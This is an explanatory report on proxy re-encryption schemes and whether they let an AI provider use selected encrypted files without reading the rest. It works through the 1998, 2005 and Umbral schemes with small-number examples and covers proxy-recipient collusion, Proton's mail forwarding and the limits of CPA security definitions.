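# Proxy re-encryption and AI services: can a provider use encrypted data item by item without reading it?

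## The problem: letting a service use some encrypted files and not others

Proxy re-encryption (PRE) is a form of public-key encryption in which an intermediary with a special key converts a ciphertext made for one person into a ciphertext for another without decrypting it. *Divertible Protocols and Atomic Proxy Cryptography* (Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, 1998) introduced the idea. Cryptographers have since proposed it for forwarding encrypted email, digital rights management and sharing files on untrusted servers. It is less clear whether PRE can also let an AI company work on selected pieces of someone's encrypted data without being able to read them.

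Suppose Ana keeps 200 files with a cloud store, including blood tests, letters from a cardiologist, tax returns and a diary. She encrypted them all on her laptop before uploading them, so the store has only the ciphertext, which is unreadable without a key, and not the plaintext, the readable original. Before an appointment, she wants an AI assistant to go through two of the blood tests and one of the letters and explain what has changed. The assistant runs on the servers of an AI provider, which is separate from the store. Ana wants the assistant to have those three files and none of the other 197.

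### How the files are locked

Ana has a public key and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the secret key, which she keeps to herself, can decrypt it.

Public-key operations are slow, so practical systems do not use them to encrypt whole files. Ateniese, Fu and colleagues (2005), in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*, timed one such encryption at 7.7 milliseconds on a desktop PC. If each operation covered 512 bits, encrypting a 40-megabyte scan would take about 625,000 operations, or some 80 minutes. Computers are faster now, but symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, still takes far less computation.

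The usual solution is hybrid encryption. Ana's laptop generates a new random symmetric key, called the data key, for each file and encrypts the file with it. It then encrypts the data key under Ana's public key and stores the result next to the file. Ateniese and colleagues call this encrypted key a lockbox. In their system, a lockbox was 512 bits long and held a 128-bit key for AES, the standard symmetric cipher.

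The store has 200 encrypted files and 200 lockboxes, and each data key opens only one file. Sharing a file only requires getting its 128-bit data key to the right party. The file itself can stay as it is, however large.

### What the provider holds when a prompt arrives

Suppose the three files do reach the assistant. Whether they are still "encrypted" depends on which kind of encryption one means.

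Encryption in transit protects data only until it reaches the provider's servers from Ana's laptop. *SharedRequest* (2026), for example, is a protocol that mixes many users' prompts so that the provider cannot tell who sent which. The user encrypts private details under the provider's public key, which hides them from everyone in between, and the provider decrypts them with its secret key.

Encryption at rest protects data on a disk from anyone who doesn't have the key. The store can't read Ana's files because only she has the secret key. A company that encrypts its disks with its own keys protects the data from anyone who steals them, but the company can still read it.

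Encryption during use keeps data encrypted while a program computes on them. Ordinary AI services do not do this. Running a trained model on an input (inference) begins with tokenisation, in which software cuts the text into short pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list. Anyone with the list can turn the numbers back into text, so tokenisation is not encryption. Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a 2025 Stanford post, that messages to and from language models "sit as plain text in the cloud, open to inspection or storage". Providers promise to limit both, and users have to trust them to do so.

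OpenAI's statements fit that description. In November 2025, its *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) put client-side encryption of ChatGPT messages on the company's long-term roadmap, as a way to make conversations inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". This implies that OpenAI could still access them. In October 2026, the company added a PIN lock for chosen chats. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, reports that the lock only keeps those chats out of the user's history and search, and doesn't change how OpenAI stores them or whether it trains on them.

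In this report, a provider can read an item if it can obtain the plaintext, even if no employee ever looks at it. The lawsuit behind OpenAI's statement shows why this test is sensible. The New York Times demanded a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI resisted, but meanwhile ran the affected chats through a procedure to remove personal details, which a company can do only to text it can read. A legal order had also required OpenAI to retain consumer ChatGPT content indefinitely, an obligation that ended on 26 September 2025 according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A provider may receive such an order even if it is sincere about privacy.

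Encrypted messaging has the same problem. End-to-end encryption prevents the company that runs a messaging service from reading its users' conversations. But Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) point out in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that some AI features need more computing power than a phone has. The text is then sent to a company server for processing.

Some research systems accept this and protect the data at a different point. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) presents GAAP, software that intercepts an AI agent's requests to outside services and blocks any disclosure of private data that the user has not permitted. But GAAP treats the user's prompt as public, and its designers expect people to leave private data out of it. Ana cannot do that if she wants to paste in her blood tests and ask what they mean.

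### The simple ways to grant access

Existing products tend to ask for access in bulk. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can search years of a Mac user's Apple Messages conversations once the user agrees. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that each have their own computer, work across whichever apps the user chooses to connect. Ana wants to choose individual files rather than whole apps, and there are a few obvious ways she could try to do this.

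She could give the AI provider her secret key. But that key opens all 200 files, plus anything that anyone encrypts to her later, and she can end the provider's access only by making a new key pair and redoing every lockbox. Blaze and colleagues add another objection, which applies even if she encrypts her secret key under the provider's public key before sending it. For the kind of cipher they used, recovering a message from the public keys and the ciphertext is hard on average if it is hard in the worst case. An attacker who also sees an encryption of the secret key faces a different problem, which may be much easier, and Blaze and colleagues could not say what guarantee, if any, would remain.

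She could leave the secret key with the store instead. The store would then decrypt the three files and encrypt them again for the AI provider. Libert and Vergnaud, in *Unidirectional Chosen-Ciphertext Secure Proxy Re-Encryption*, a paper first presented in 2008, call this the naive approach. An honest store would send only those three files, but it could now read everything Ana has. Ateniese and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier encrypted file systems in which a trusted server handed out the keys. A dishonest operator could decrypt any file on the system, and even an honest operator would hold a collection of keys that attackers would want to steal.

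Ana could also give the provider access herself. She could download the three files, decrypt them and encrypt them again for the provider, but hybrid encryption lets her transfer far less data. She fetches only the three lockboxes that hold the files' data keys, opens them with her secret key, and encrypts the data keys under the provider's public key. The store learns no plaintext, and the provider can open only those three files. This method is hard to improve on for a question that takes one afternoon.

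Its drawback is that Ana, or a device holding her secret key, has to take part every time. Mambo and Okamoto had already found more efficient ways to pass a ciphertext to someone else than decrypting and re-encrypting it, but Blaze and colleagues objected that the original keyholder still had to be online to convert each message. That is tolerable for a single appointment. But an always-on agent may need next month's blood test at three in the morning, so Ana must either keep her secret key online at all times or make the agent wait until she wakes up.

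### What proxy re-encryption offers instead

With proxy re-encryption, Ana doesn't need to be present or give the store her secret key. In the schemes of Ateniese and colleagues, she combines her secret key with the AI provider's public key once to make a re-encryption key, which she gives to the store. She can then take her secret key back offline. When the provider asks for a file, the store applies the re-encryption key to the file's lockbox to make a new lockbox that the provider can open with its own secret key. The provider takes out the data key and decrypts the file. The store never has the data key or the file in readable form.

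In this arrangement, Ana is the owner, the store is the proxy and the AI provider is the recipient. The papers mostly call the owner the "delegator" and the recipient the "delegatee", or name them Alice and Bob. *What about Bob?* (Cohen, 2017) also names the proxy Polly.

The proxy in these papers is semi-trusted, meaning that the owner expects it to follow the protocol but assumes it will also study all the data it handles. (Ateniese and colleagues call the same server both "semi-trusted" and "untrusted".) Such a proxy can still refuse to convert a lockbox, in which case the assistant gets nothing. It can also convert one that Ana never meant to share, because a re-encryption key of this basic kind works on every lockbox under the same public key. With a plain scheme, then, Ana relies on the store to keep the provider out of the other 197 files. Later schemes limit which lockboxes the re-encryption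 key itself can convert.

Ateniese and colleagues built a working file system on this plan, which they believed was the first implementation of proxy re-encryption. A user's computer fetched an encrypted block of data from a storage machine, sent the lockbox to a separate access control server, which acted as the proxy, for conversion, and opened the converted lockbox with the user's own secret key.

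The slowdown depended on how much data each key covered. With one data key per file, reading 1,000 one-kilobyte files took about 44 seconds longer than on the same system without re-encryption, mostly because of network delay and the conversions themselves. With a separate key for every block, it took about 87 seconds longer. The difference was far greater for a single 40-megabyte file. One key for the whole file required two conversions and caused no discernible slowdown, while a key per block required 5,124 conversions, which the researchers judged prohibitively slow.

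They concluded that people would share whole files or collections of files, not parts of a file. The same limit applies to Ana, who can share a letter but not its second page alone, unless that page has its own data key.

### Reading and computing

Proxy re-encryption is designed to keep the proxy from reading the data. Ateniese and colleagues prove their schemes secure even if the proxy publishes every re-encryption key it has. That result covers a proxy acting alone, but not one that pools its keys with a recipient.

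Cryptographers designed these schemes so that Bob could read Alice's mail. Blaze and colleagues state that the owner must trust the recipient unconditionally. Ateniese and colleagues give the example of a hospital that delegates access to a local pharmacy. They would like a scheme that prevents the pharmacy from passing its decryption power on to a drug company, but they knew of none. They concede that even with such a scheme, the pharmacy could decrypt the files and forward the plaintext. An AI provider in the pharmacy's position can read Ana's three files just as well as if she had pasted them into a chat window. Whether it can learn anything about the other 197 depends on exactly what a given scheme's proof covers.

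Ana wants an explanation of her results without the provider possessing them, so computing on her file without reading it is closer to what she needs. Converting a lockbox does not make this possible, because it only changes who can open the file. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a framework for AI agents that work together on private data, handles access and computation at separate levels. Level 2 uses identity-based encryption, in which a string such as an email address or a role serves as the public key and whoever has the matching secret key can decrypt. Level 3 covers computing on data that stay encrypted. For this level, its developers measured the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server work on ciphertexts and return an encrypted result that it cannot open. Biderman and colleagues instead ran the model inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory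 the machine's operator is meant to be unable to inspect. The model still works on tokenised plaintext inside the enclave.

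## How the conversion works, and what proxy and recipient can do together

To convert a lockbox, the store replaces the secret number that ties it to Ana with one that ties it to the recipient, whom the papers call Bob. In Ana's case, Bob is the AI provider. The conversion takes a single operation in the scheme that Blaze and colleagues published in 1998. With small numbers, anyone can follow that operation by hand and see how the store and Bob can work out Ana's secret key if they pool what they know.

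### The 1998 scheme

The scheme uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. With the prime 23, for example, the powers of 4 are 4, 16, 18, 3, 12, 2, 8, 9, 13, 6 and 1, after which they repeat. The cycle has 11 steps, so 4 has order 11, and adding 11 to an exponent doesn't change the result. Exponents can also be divided. For example, 1/3 is 4 modulo 11, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 11.

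Computing a power from its exponent is fast even when the numbers are enormous. Finding the exponent from the power is the discrete logarithm problem, and the scheme relies on nobody having a fast way to solve it.

Everyone shares the same prime and the same base, written g. Ana's secret key is a random exponent a, and her public key is g^a. Bob has a secret key b and a public key g^b. To lock a data key m for Ana, her laptop picks a new random number r and computes a pair of numbers:

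(m·g^r, g^(ar))

The left-hand number is the data key, m, multiplied by a mask, g^r. The right-hand number lets Ana recover the mask. Anyone can make it by raising her public key to the power r, but only someone who knows her secret key, a, can undo that step. Ana raises the right-hand number to the power 1/a, which leaves g^r, and divides the left-hand number by g^r to get m.

Blaze and colleagues adapted this from ElGamal, a 1985 cipher. They rearranged it so that the left-hand number doesn't depend on who the message is for. To redirect the lockbox to Bob, the proxy only has to turn g^(ar) into g^(br).

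It could do that by raising g^(ar) to the power 1/a and then to the power b, but it would need both secret keys. The solution is to combine the two steps beforehand. The re-encryption key is the single number b/a, and

(g^(ar))^(b/a) = g^(br)

The mask g^r never appears on the store's computer. The converted lockbox, (m·g^r, g^(br)), is what Ana's laptop would have produced by encrypting m for Bob with the same r. Bob opens it with 1/b, just as Ana opens hers with 1/a.

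Suppose that a = 3, b = 7, r = 5 and m = 13. The whole exchange then looks like this:

| Step | Formula | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys of Ana and Bob | g^a and g^b | 4^3 = 18 and 4^7 = 8 |
| Mask | g^r | 4^5 = 12 |
| Lockbox for Ana | (m·g^r, g^(ar)) | (13 × 12, 18^5) = (18, 3) |
| Re-encryption key, modulo 11 | b/a | 7 × 4 = 28 = 6 |
| Converted lockbox for Bob | (m·g^r, g^(br)) | (18, 3^6) = (18, 16) |
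| Bob recovers the mask | (g^(br))^(1/b) | 16^8 = 12 |
| Bob recovers the data key | m·g^r / g^r | 18/12 = 13 |

(In the 1998 paper, g generates all the non-zero remainders, so exponents repeat after p − 1 steps. The table uses a smaller cycle and computes b/a modulo the prime q, where p = 2q + 1, as Ateniese and colleagues do when they describe the scheme.)

### What the store can do alone

The store holds the re-encryption key, 6, so it knows that b is six times a modulo 11. Ten different pairs of keys satisfy this. The public keys, 18 and 8, determine which pair is correct, but the store would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find it. That takes seconds modulo 23, but real systems use groups in which the cycle is around 2^252 steps long.

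Blaze and colleagues proved that recovering m from the ciphertext, the public keys and any number of published re-encryption keys is at least as hard as the Diffie-Hellman problem of computing g^(xy) from g^x and g^y. They also argue informally that a re-encryption key is safe to publish. Anyone can pick a random number s and treat it as a re-encryption key from Ana to an invented person whose public key is (g^a)^s. Nobody knows that person's secret key, but the fake re-encryption key and public key look just like real ones. Publishing a real re-encryption key therefore gives an eavesdropper no more help in reading Ana's files than a fake one they could make themselves.

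However, the store can also invert the key, which Ana may not have intended. Since 1/6 is 2 modulo 11, this gives the store a/b, which converts Bob's lockboxes into lockboxes for Ana. A scheme that allows this is called two-way, or bidirectional. In a one-way (unidirectional) scheme, the key from Ana to Bob can't be used in the other direction.

Blaze and colleagues knew this was a limitation. They called such schemes symmetric because each side has to trust the other. Blaze announced a draft on a mailing list in Blaze (1997), *Proxy Cryptography draft available*, and asked whether anyone could find "any real practical application for symmetric proxy functions". In the published paper, Blaze and colleagues wrote that one-way schemes were probably much more useful in practice, but that they had not yet found a secure one.

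The store can also combine conversion keys. Suppose Bob has delegated to Carol, whose secret key is 5. The store then holds c/b, which is 7 modulo 11. Multiplying 6 by 7 gives 42, or 9 modulo 11. This is c/a, the key that converts Ana's lockboxes directly for Carol, although Ana never agreed to that. A scheme is multi-hop if the proxy can convert a ciphertext that it has already converted once, and single-hop if it can't. The 1998 scheme is multi-hop and transitive, meaning that the proxy can create new delegations from old ones.

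Calculating b/a is also inconvenient because it requires both secret keys. *NuCypher KMS* (Egorov, Wilkison and Nuñez, 2017) calls a scheme interactive if it has this requirement, and non-interactive if the owner's secret key and the recipient's public key are enough.

Ana can avoid this simply by generating a throwaway secret key e. She gives the store e/a and encrypts e under Bob's ordinary public key. The store sends Bob the encrypted e along with each converted lockbox. Bob decrypts e and uses it to open the lockbox. Ana never learns Bob's secret key, and the two-way property becomes harmless because nobody encrypts anything else to the throwaway key. Ateniese and colleagues mention this fix but object to the extra keys. Egorov and colleagues adopted it for their system because it was fast.

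### What Bob and the store can do together

Bob knows that b is 7, and the store knows that b/a is 6. Dividing one by the other modulo 11 gives

7/6 = 7 × 2 = 14 = 3

which is Ana's secret key. The calculation is just as easy with numbers of realistic size, because it involves no discrete logarithm. The throwaway key doesn't prevent it either, since Bob has e, the store has e/a, and e divided by e/a is again a.

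With a, they can open all 200 of Ana's lockboxes and anything that anyone encrypts to her later. They could also open the 200 without calculating a, because the store could convert every lockbox and Bob could open them with his own key. Egorov and colleagues did not prioritize resistance to collusion for this reason. They argued that an attacker who has both the re-encryption key and Bob's secret key can already read whatever Ana's key opens, so extracting her key matters only if she also uses it for something else, such as signing.

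That is mostly right, since Ana already depends on the store to keep Bob out of the other 197 files. But extracting the key also lets Bob pass a to somebody else without revealing his own secret key. That person can then open Ana's lockboxes without help from Bob or the store.

An intermediate design made delegation one-way but kept this weakness. *Proxy Cryptography Revisited* (Ivan and Dodis, 2003) lets a proxy and a party nicknamed the "FBI" do together what a user can do, although neither can do it alone. In the ElGamal version, as Ateniese and colleagues describe it, Ana splits her secret key s into two random parts that add up to s. The store uses its part to remove some of the mask from a ciphertext, and Bob uses his part to remove the rest. Nobody can reverse the delegation, because it doesn't use Bob's own key. But Bob has to keep another secret for each person who delegates to him,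 and he and the store can recover s by adding their parts.

### The pairing scheme of 2005

Ateniese and colleagues wanted a one-way scheme in which Bob needs only his own key, and in which collusion doesn't reveal a. They used a pairing, a function e that takes two elements of one group and returns an element of a different group. (A group here is a set such as the eleven powers of 4 above, whose members one can multiply and divide.) A pairing multiplies the exponents of its inputs:

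e(g^x, g^y) = Z^(xy), where Z = e(g, g)

This lets the store multiply two exponents without knowing either. It can do so only once, because the result is in the second group and the pairing accepts inputs only from the first.

Ana's public key is still g^a and Bob's is g^b. To delegate, Ana raises Bob's public key to the power 1/a, which gives the re-encryption key g^(b/a). She needs nothing secret from Bob, so the scheme is non-interactive. A lockbox that the store can convert has the form

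(g^(ar), m·Z^r)

The mask is now Z^r. To convert the lockbox, the store pairs its left-hand part with the re-encryption key:

e(g^(ar), g^(b/a)) = Z^(br)

Bob receives (Z^(br), m·Z^r), raises the first part to the power 1/b to get Z^r, and divides the second part by Z^r to recover m. Ana can open the original lockbox by pairing g^(ar) with g and raising the result to the power 1/a, which also gives Z^r.

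We can reuse the exponents from the earlier example, although in a real system nobody would see them. The re-encryption key is g^6, and the left-hand part of the lockbox is g^15, which equals g^4. Pairing them gives Z^24, which equals Z^2. Bob raises this to the power 8, his value of 1/b, and gets Z^16, which equals Z^5. This is the right mask because r is 5.

To convert Bob's lockboxes for Ana, the store would need g^(a/b). In the 1998 scheme, it had the number b/a and could invert it. Here it has only g^(b/a), and the scheme relies on the store being unable to compute g^(a/b) from that. The scheme is therefore one-way. It is also single-hop, because the left-hand part of a converted lockbox is in the second group and cannot go through the pairing again. The store cannot combine keys either. Pairing g^(b/a) with g^(c/b) gives Z^(c/a), which is also in the second group and so cannot serve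 as a re-encryption key for Carol.

Now suppose that Bob and the store collude. Bob raises the re-encryption key to the power 1/b:

(g^(b/a))^(1/b) = g^(1/a)

In the example, (g^6)^8 is g^48, or g^4, and 4 is indeed 1/3 modulo 11. Getting from g^(1/a) to a would mean solving a discrete logarithm, so Ana's secret key is safe. But g^(1/a) is enough to open any convertible lockbox, because

e(g^(ar), g^(1/a)) = Z^r

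Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge that g^(1/a) "would allow anyone to decrypt" Alice's convertible ciphertexts. In their comparison of schemes, they put "safe" in quotation marks in the row on collusion, and a footnote to the entry for their own scheme limits the claim to the "master secret key only", meaning a. They also point out that Bob and the proxy could decrypt those ciphertexts anyway, as in the 1998 scheme.

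The scheme does protect a different kind of ciphertext under the same public key. The sender can produce (Z^(ar), m·Z^r), which nobody can convert. Its left-hand part is already in the second group, so it cannot be paired with g^(1/a), and opening it requires the exponent a itself. Ateniese and colleagues call these first-level encryptions and the convertible ones second-level. They suggest that a sender might use first-level encryption for a message to Alice alone and second-level encryption for a message that her secretary may also read.

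Ana could lock her diary this way, and Bob and the store could not open it even by colluding. But she would have to decide this when she encrypts the diary, and she would have to make a new lockbox if she later wanted an assistant to read it. The blood tests and letters she might want to share some day must all be convertible, so collusion exposes all of them, including those she never chose to share.

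### Protecting the secret key itself

Ateniese and colleagues call this limited guarantee master secret security. Even if the proxy and any number of recipients pool all their keys, they have only a negligible chance of computing the owner's secret key. The researchers admit that this may seem very weak at first glance, since the colluders can still read delegated messages. But it protects the ciphertexts that nobody can convert, and it may let Ana sign documents with the same key. In standard signature schemes such as Schnorr's, the signer in effect proves that she knows a, and someone who has only g^(1/a) cannot do that.

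Every re-encryption key that Ana issues in the scheme above is a public value raised to the power 1/a, and the scheme's security appears to require that a stays hidden however many of these keys an attacker collects. Its designers found this plausible, but it was an extra assumption, so they designed a variant that gives each user two secret numbers. Ana's are a1 and a2, and her public key consists of Z^(a1) and g^(a2). She computes the re-encryption key for Bob, g^(a1·b2), from her a1 and his public g^(b2). A convertible lockbox is (g^r, m·Z^(a1·r)), and the store converts it by pairing g^r with the re-encryption key. If Bob and the store collude, they get g^(a1), which again opens all of Ana's convertible lockboxes but is not a1 itself.

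The proof of master secret security for this variant shows that any method of extracting Ana's secret number a1 would also solve discrete logarithms. Suppose that some coalition of proxy and recipients could always calculate a1, and that a mathematician has a value g^x and wants to find x. She computes Z^x by pairing g with g^x and gives it to the coalition as part of Ana's public key. She also makes up the recipients' secret keys herself. For a recipient whose second secret number is b2, she can then produce the re-encryption key g^(x·b2) by raising g^x to the power b2, without knowing x. The coalition now has everything it would have in real life, so it can calculate Ana's secret number, which is x, and give it to the mathematician.

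The variant does not stop the pharmacy from passing its decryption power on to a drug company. Ateniese and colleagues call a scheme non-transferable if Bob must expose his own secret key to give someone else the means to decrypt Ana's files without him. In their schemes he doesn't have to, because he and the store can hand over g^(1/a) or g^(a1) instead. In 2006 they called non-transferability the main open problem in the field. Their formal definition explicitly allows Bob to transfer the right to decrypt, on the grounds that Ana already trusts him enough to delegate to him.

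### Splitting the re-encryption key

Ana could guard against one store helping Bob by dividing the store's role among several parties. Ateniese and colleagues credit Jakobsson with a 1999 protocol of this kind, in which each party controls a share of the re-encryption key and the owner's keys stay safe as long as some of the parties are honest.

NuCypher built a system around the idea, in which a network of independently run computers would be paid to re-encrypt data. In the 2017 design, Egorov and colleagues proposed splitting a pairing-based re-encryption key among m computers, all of which would have to take part in each conversion. A recipient would then need the help of all m to get around the owner's conditions. But if even one computer went offline, Bob would lose access to files he is allowed to read.

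David Nuñez's scheme Umbral, whose specification is in NuCypher's *umbral-doc*, relaxes this requirement. Ana chooses the number of proxies, N, and a threshold, t. Any t of the N proxies can carry out a conversion together, and fewer than t cannot. ("Umbral" is Spanish for "threshold".)

Umbral combines ideas from the 1998 scheme with Shamir's secret sharing, a 1979 method of dividing a number among several people. For a threshold of two, one draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. A single point doesn't help, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. For a higher threshold t, the line becomes a curve that takes t points to determine.

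Ana splits the number a/d, where d is a one-time value that only she and Bob can calculate. She calculates it from a fresh random number and his public key, and he calculates it from a value she publishes and his secret key. Each proxy raises the numbers in the lockbox to the power of its share. Bob combines t of the results, which has the same effect as raising the numbers in the lockbox to the power a/d, and then raises the combined result to the power d. This cancels d and gives him what Ana would have computed with a. Nobody has to put the re-encryption key together.

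With a = 3 and d = 5, again modulo 11, a/d is 3 × 9 = 27, which reduces to 5. Ana picks the line 5 + 4x and gives three proxies its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 9, 2 and 6. If two of the proxies cheat, say those with 9 and 2, they can find the line's value at x = 0 by computing 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, which reduces to 5. If Bob then tells them d, they can multiply a/d by d to get 5 × 5 = 25, which reduces to 3, Ana's secret key.

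So if t proxies collude with Bob, Umbral fails as completely as the 1998 scheme did, because together they can obtain a itself and not just g^(1/a). The proxies can't do this without Bob. In the actual scheme, they don't know the positions of their points on the curve, because calculating those takes either Ana's secret key or Bob's. Even if they had a/d, they could learn no more from it without d than the single proxy could learn from b/a in 1998.

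Umbral also lets Bob check the proxies' work. Ana signs a value that commits each proxy to its share, and the proxy attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it used that share, without revealing the share itself. Bob can then reject a proxy that returns random numbers. But the proof shows only that the conversion was correct, so a proxy can convert Ana's diary for Bob against her wishes and still attach a valid proof.

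The scheme still assumes that fewer than t proxies will cooperate with Bob. A high threshold makes this assumption more likely to hold, but if N − t + 1 proxies are unavailable, the conversion stops. There is also no way to tell from the mathematics whether ten proxies have ten different owners. NuCypher's software documentation describes the proxies as semi-trusted, like the single proxy in the older schemes.

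To discourage collusion, Egorov and colleagues proposed that the operator of each computer put down a deposit and lose it if anyone proved that the computer had leaked a re-encryption key. They also wanted to keep operators from finding out whose data they were converting, so that operators wouldn't know whom to approach with an offer. They left the design of an anonymous protocol for later and planned the first release without one. They expected collusion to become less likely as more computers joined the network.

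A deposit is a good deterrent against publishing a key, but it may not deter an operator who secretly keeps converting lockboxes for a paying recipient, since there may be no leaked key to find. Egorov and colleagues worried that recipients might bribe operators to keep their access after the owner had withdrawn it.

### Encrypted email forwarding at Proton

Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, uses proxy re-encryption to forward mail for its paying customers. Suppose Ana wants her incoming mail to go to Bob as well. As Proton describes the feature, her software generates a new private key and sends it to Bob with end-to-end encryption. It also calculates a "proxy factor" and uploads it to Proton's servers. The servers use the factor to convert messages for Bob, and Proton says it cannot use the factor to decrypt the messages or convert them to any other key. This method works only between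 Proton addresses. If Ana forwards her mail to an outside address, Proton switches off end-to-end encryption for all mail sent to the address she forwards from.

The method comes from *OpenPGP Email Forwarding Via Diverted Elliptic Curve Diffie-Hellman Key Exchanges* (Vial-Prado and Wussler, 2022). OpenPGP is an open standard for encrypted email. Vial-Prado and Wussler chose the 1998 scheme over newer ones because the people who write to Ana usually don't know that she forwards her mail, so their software has to be able to encrypt messages in the ordinary way.

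In the kind of OpenPGP encryption they use, the sender picks a random x, attaches g^x to the message, and derives the encryption key from g^(ax). Ana can compute g^(ax) too by raising g^x to the power a. To forward the message, the server raises g^x to the proxy factor, a/b, and puts the result in its place. Here b is the new private key that Ana made for Bob. Bob raises the value he receives to the power b and gets g^(ax). The factor is the inverse of the 1998 key because the mask, g^(ax), now contains a. (The actual system uses the elliptic curve Curve25519, on which cryptographers write multiples of a point instead of powers of a number.)

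The server does one multiplication on the curve per message, which takes negligible computation. Bob's software needs a small change because OpenPGP mixes the fingerprint of the intended recipient's key into the encryption key, so his software has to use Ana's fingerprint instead of his own. The scheme is two-way, but that doesn't matter here because Bob uses the new key only for Ana's forwarded mail. It is also transitive, so if Bob forwards Ana's mail on to Carol, a dishonest server could bypass him and send it straight to Carol.

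*Automatic Forwarding for ECDH Curve25519 OpenPGP messages* (Wussler, 2023) describes how other email providers could support the same method. Wussler, who works at Proton, submitted it as a draft to the body that publishes internet standards, but it expired in January 2024. The draft includes precautions against an attacker who sends Ana specially constructed messages and studies how the server converts them. For example, the server must refuse certain points on the curve for which the result would leak information about the proxy factor. Proton's forwarding also doesn't yet work with the new keys that Proton is introducing to protect mail against future quantum computers, so turning on that protection pauses end-to-end encrypted forwarding, according to Proton.

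Wussler acknowledges in the draft's security section that any recipient who colludes with the proxy can recover the secret part of the owner's encryption key. In the running example, the proxy factor is 3/7, or 2 modulo 11. Multiplying it by Bob's secret, 7, gives 14, which is 3 modulo 11, Ana's secret. Bob and the proxy can then decrypt every message encrypted with her key, including mail that arrived before the forwarding began. They cannot forge Ana's signature, because OpenPGP uses a separate key for signing. Wussler suggests that the owner generate a new encryption key just for the forwarding period, which would limit the damage to mail from that period. He also requires the server to delete the proxy factor when the forwarding ends, so that someone who breaks in later cannot combine it with Bob's key.

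Proton lets users forward only some of their mail, selected by sender, subject or attachment. This feature is the closest Proton comes to what Ana wants for her files, and it is where collusion matters most. The filters run on Proton's servers, and Vial-Prado and Wussler write that they "rely purely on trust", since a misbehaving server could forward everything. They advise avoiding filters altogether, using short-lived keys, and retiring those keys once the forwarding stops. Otherwise, they say, users must assume either that nobody can collude with the mail server or that the recipient can be trusted with the unforwarded messages too. Ana cannot assume she can trust her AI provider with the files she doesn't share, and if the same company ran the store, it would hold both numbers from the start.

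## What the proofs promise, and against whom

Even if Ana picks a store that has no ties to her AI provider, and the two never pool their keys, she needs to know what the provider alone can learn from the lockboxes the store converts for it. In 2017, Cohen pointed out that the basic security definition for proxy re-encryption leaves this question almost entirely open.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers define security with an imaginary game between a referee and an attacker. For ordinary public-key encryption, the referee makes a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The referee encrypts one of them at random and gives the attacker the ciphertext, called the challenge. The attacker then guesses which message it contains. Random guessing is right half the time, so the cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power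 can do noticeably better.

This test is demanding because if a ciphertext leaked even one bit about its content, the attacker could pick two messages that differ in that bit and win. The attacker can also encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the challenge. This is one reason Ana's laptop picks a new random number r for every lockbox. Otherwise, the same data key would always produce the same lockbox.

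Cryptographers call this security against chosen-plaintext attacks, or CPA security, because the attacker can encrypt any message it likes. In Ana's case, the two messages are data keys. If the provider can't tell which of two data keys is in the diary's lockbox, the lockbox doesn't help it decrypt the diary.

### The CPA definition for re-encryption

Proxy re-encryption involves many users, so the referee makes a key pair for each. The attacker gets all the public keys, along with the secret keys of the users who are corrupt. The other users are honest, and their secret keys stay hidden. The attacker can request re-encryption keys and conversions, and at some point it receives a challenge encrypted for an honest user of its choice.

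The referee has to refuse some requests, or the attacker would always win. For example, if the attacker had a re-encryption key from Ana to a corrupt Bob, it could convert the challenge and decrypt it with Bob's secret key. So the referee never gives out re-encryption keys from honest users to corrupt ones. It does give out keys between honest users, so the game covers a store that holds such keys and tries to read the files.

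(These rules are for one-way schemes. In a two-way scheme, the referee must also refuse keys from corrupt users to honest ones. In the 1998 scheme, a key from Bob to Ana is a/b, and an attacker who knows b can multiply the two to get a.)

Under the CPA definition, the referee also refuses to convert any ciphertext from an honest user to a corrupt one. This restriction goes much further than the previous one, because the corrupt Bob in this game never receives anything. A proof of CPA security therefore covers attacks by the store and by strangers to whom Ana has delegated nothing, but not attacks by the AI provider once the store has converted a file for it.

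### Cohen's counterexample

To show how much this omission matters, Cohen describes a deliberately bad scheme that works with a suitable public-key cipher. Ana delegates to Bob by encrypting her secret key under his public key, and the result is the re-encryption key. The store "converts" a lockbox by attaching this encrypted secret key and sending both to Bob, who decrypts Ana's secret key and uses it to open the lockbox.

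This is the first of the simple methods that Ana rejected, giving the provider her secret key, except that the store now delivers the key. Cohen calls this method the trivial scheme and proves that it is CPA secure.

The proof needs a cipher with circular security. Such a cipher stays secure even if the attacker sees users' secret keys encrypted under one another's public keys, the situation that worried Blaze and colleagues. More exactly, the attacker can't tell these encryptions from encryptions of zeros.

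Now suppose that some attacker could win the CPA game against the trivial scheme 60% of the time. The only re-encryption keys it needs from the referee are those between honest users, and each of them is one honest user's secret key encrypted for another. Replace all of these, and the challenge as well, with encryptions of zeros. The challenge no longer contains either message, so the attacker can win only 50% of the time. Anyone could then tell real encryptions from zeros by watching how often the attacker wins, which circular security rules out. So there is no such attacker. (Known ciphers with circular security under standard assumptions require an upper limit on the number of public keys, and Cohen's result has the same limit.)

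Yet Bob gets Ana's secret key with the first lockbox the store converts for him. The provider could then open the other 199 lockboxes without the store converting them. This happens even when everyone follows the protocol, whereas the collusion attacks on real schemes need a dishonest store.

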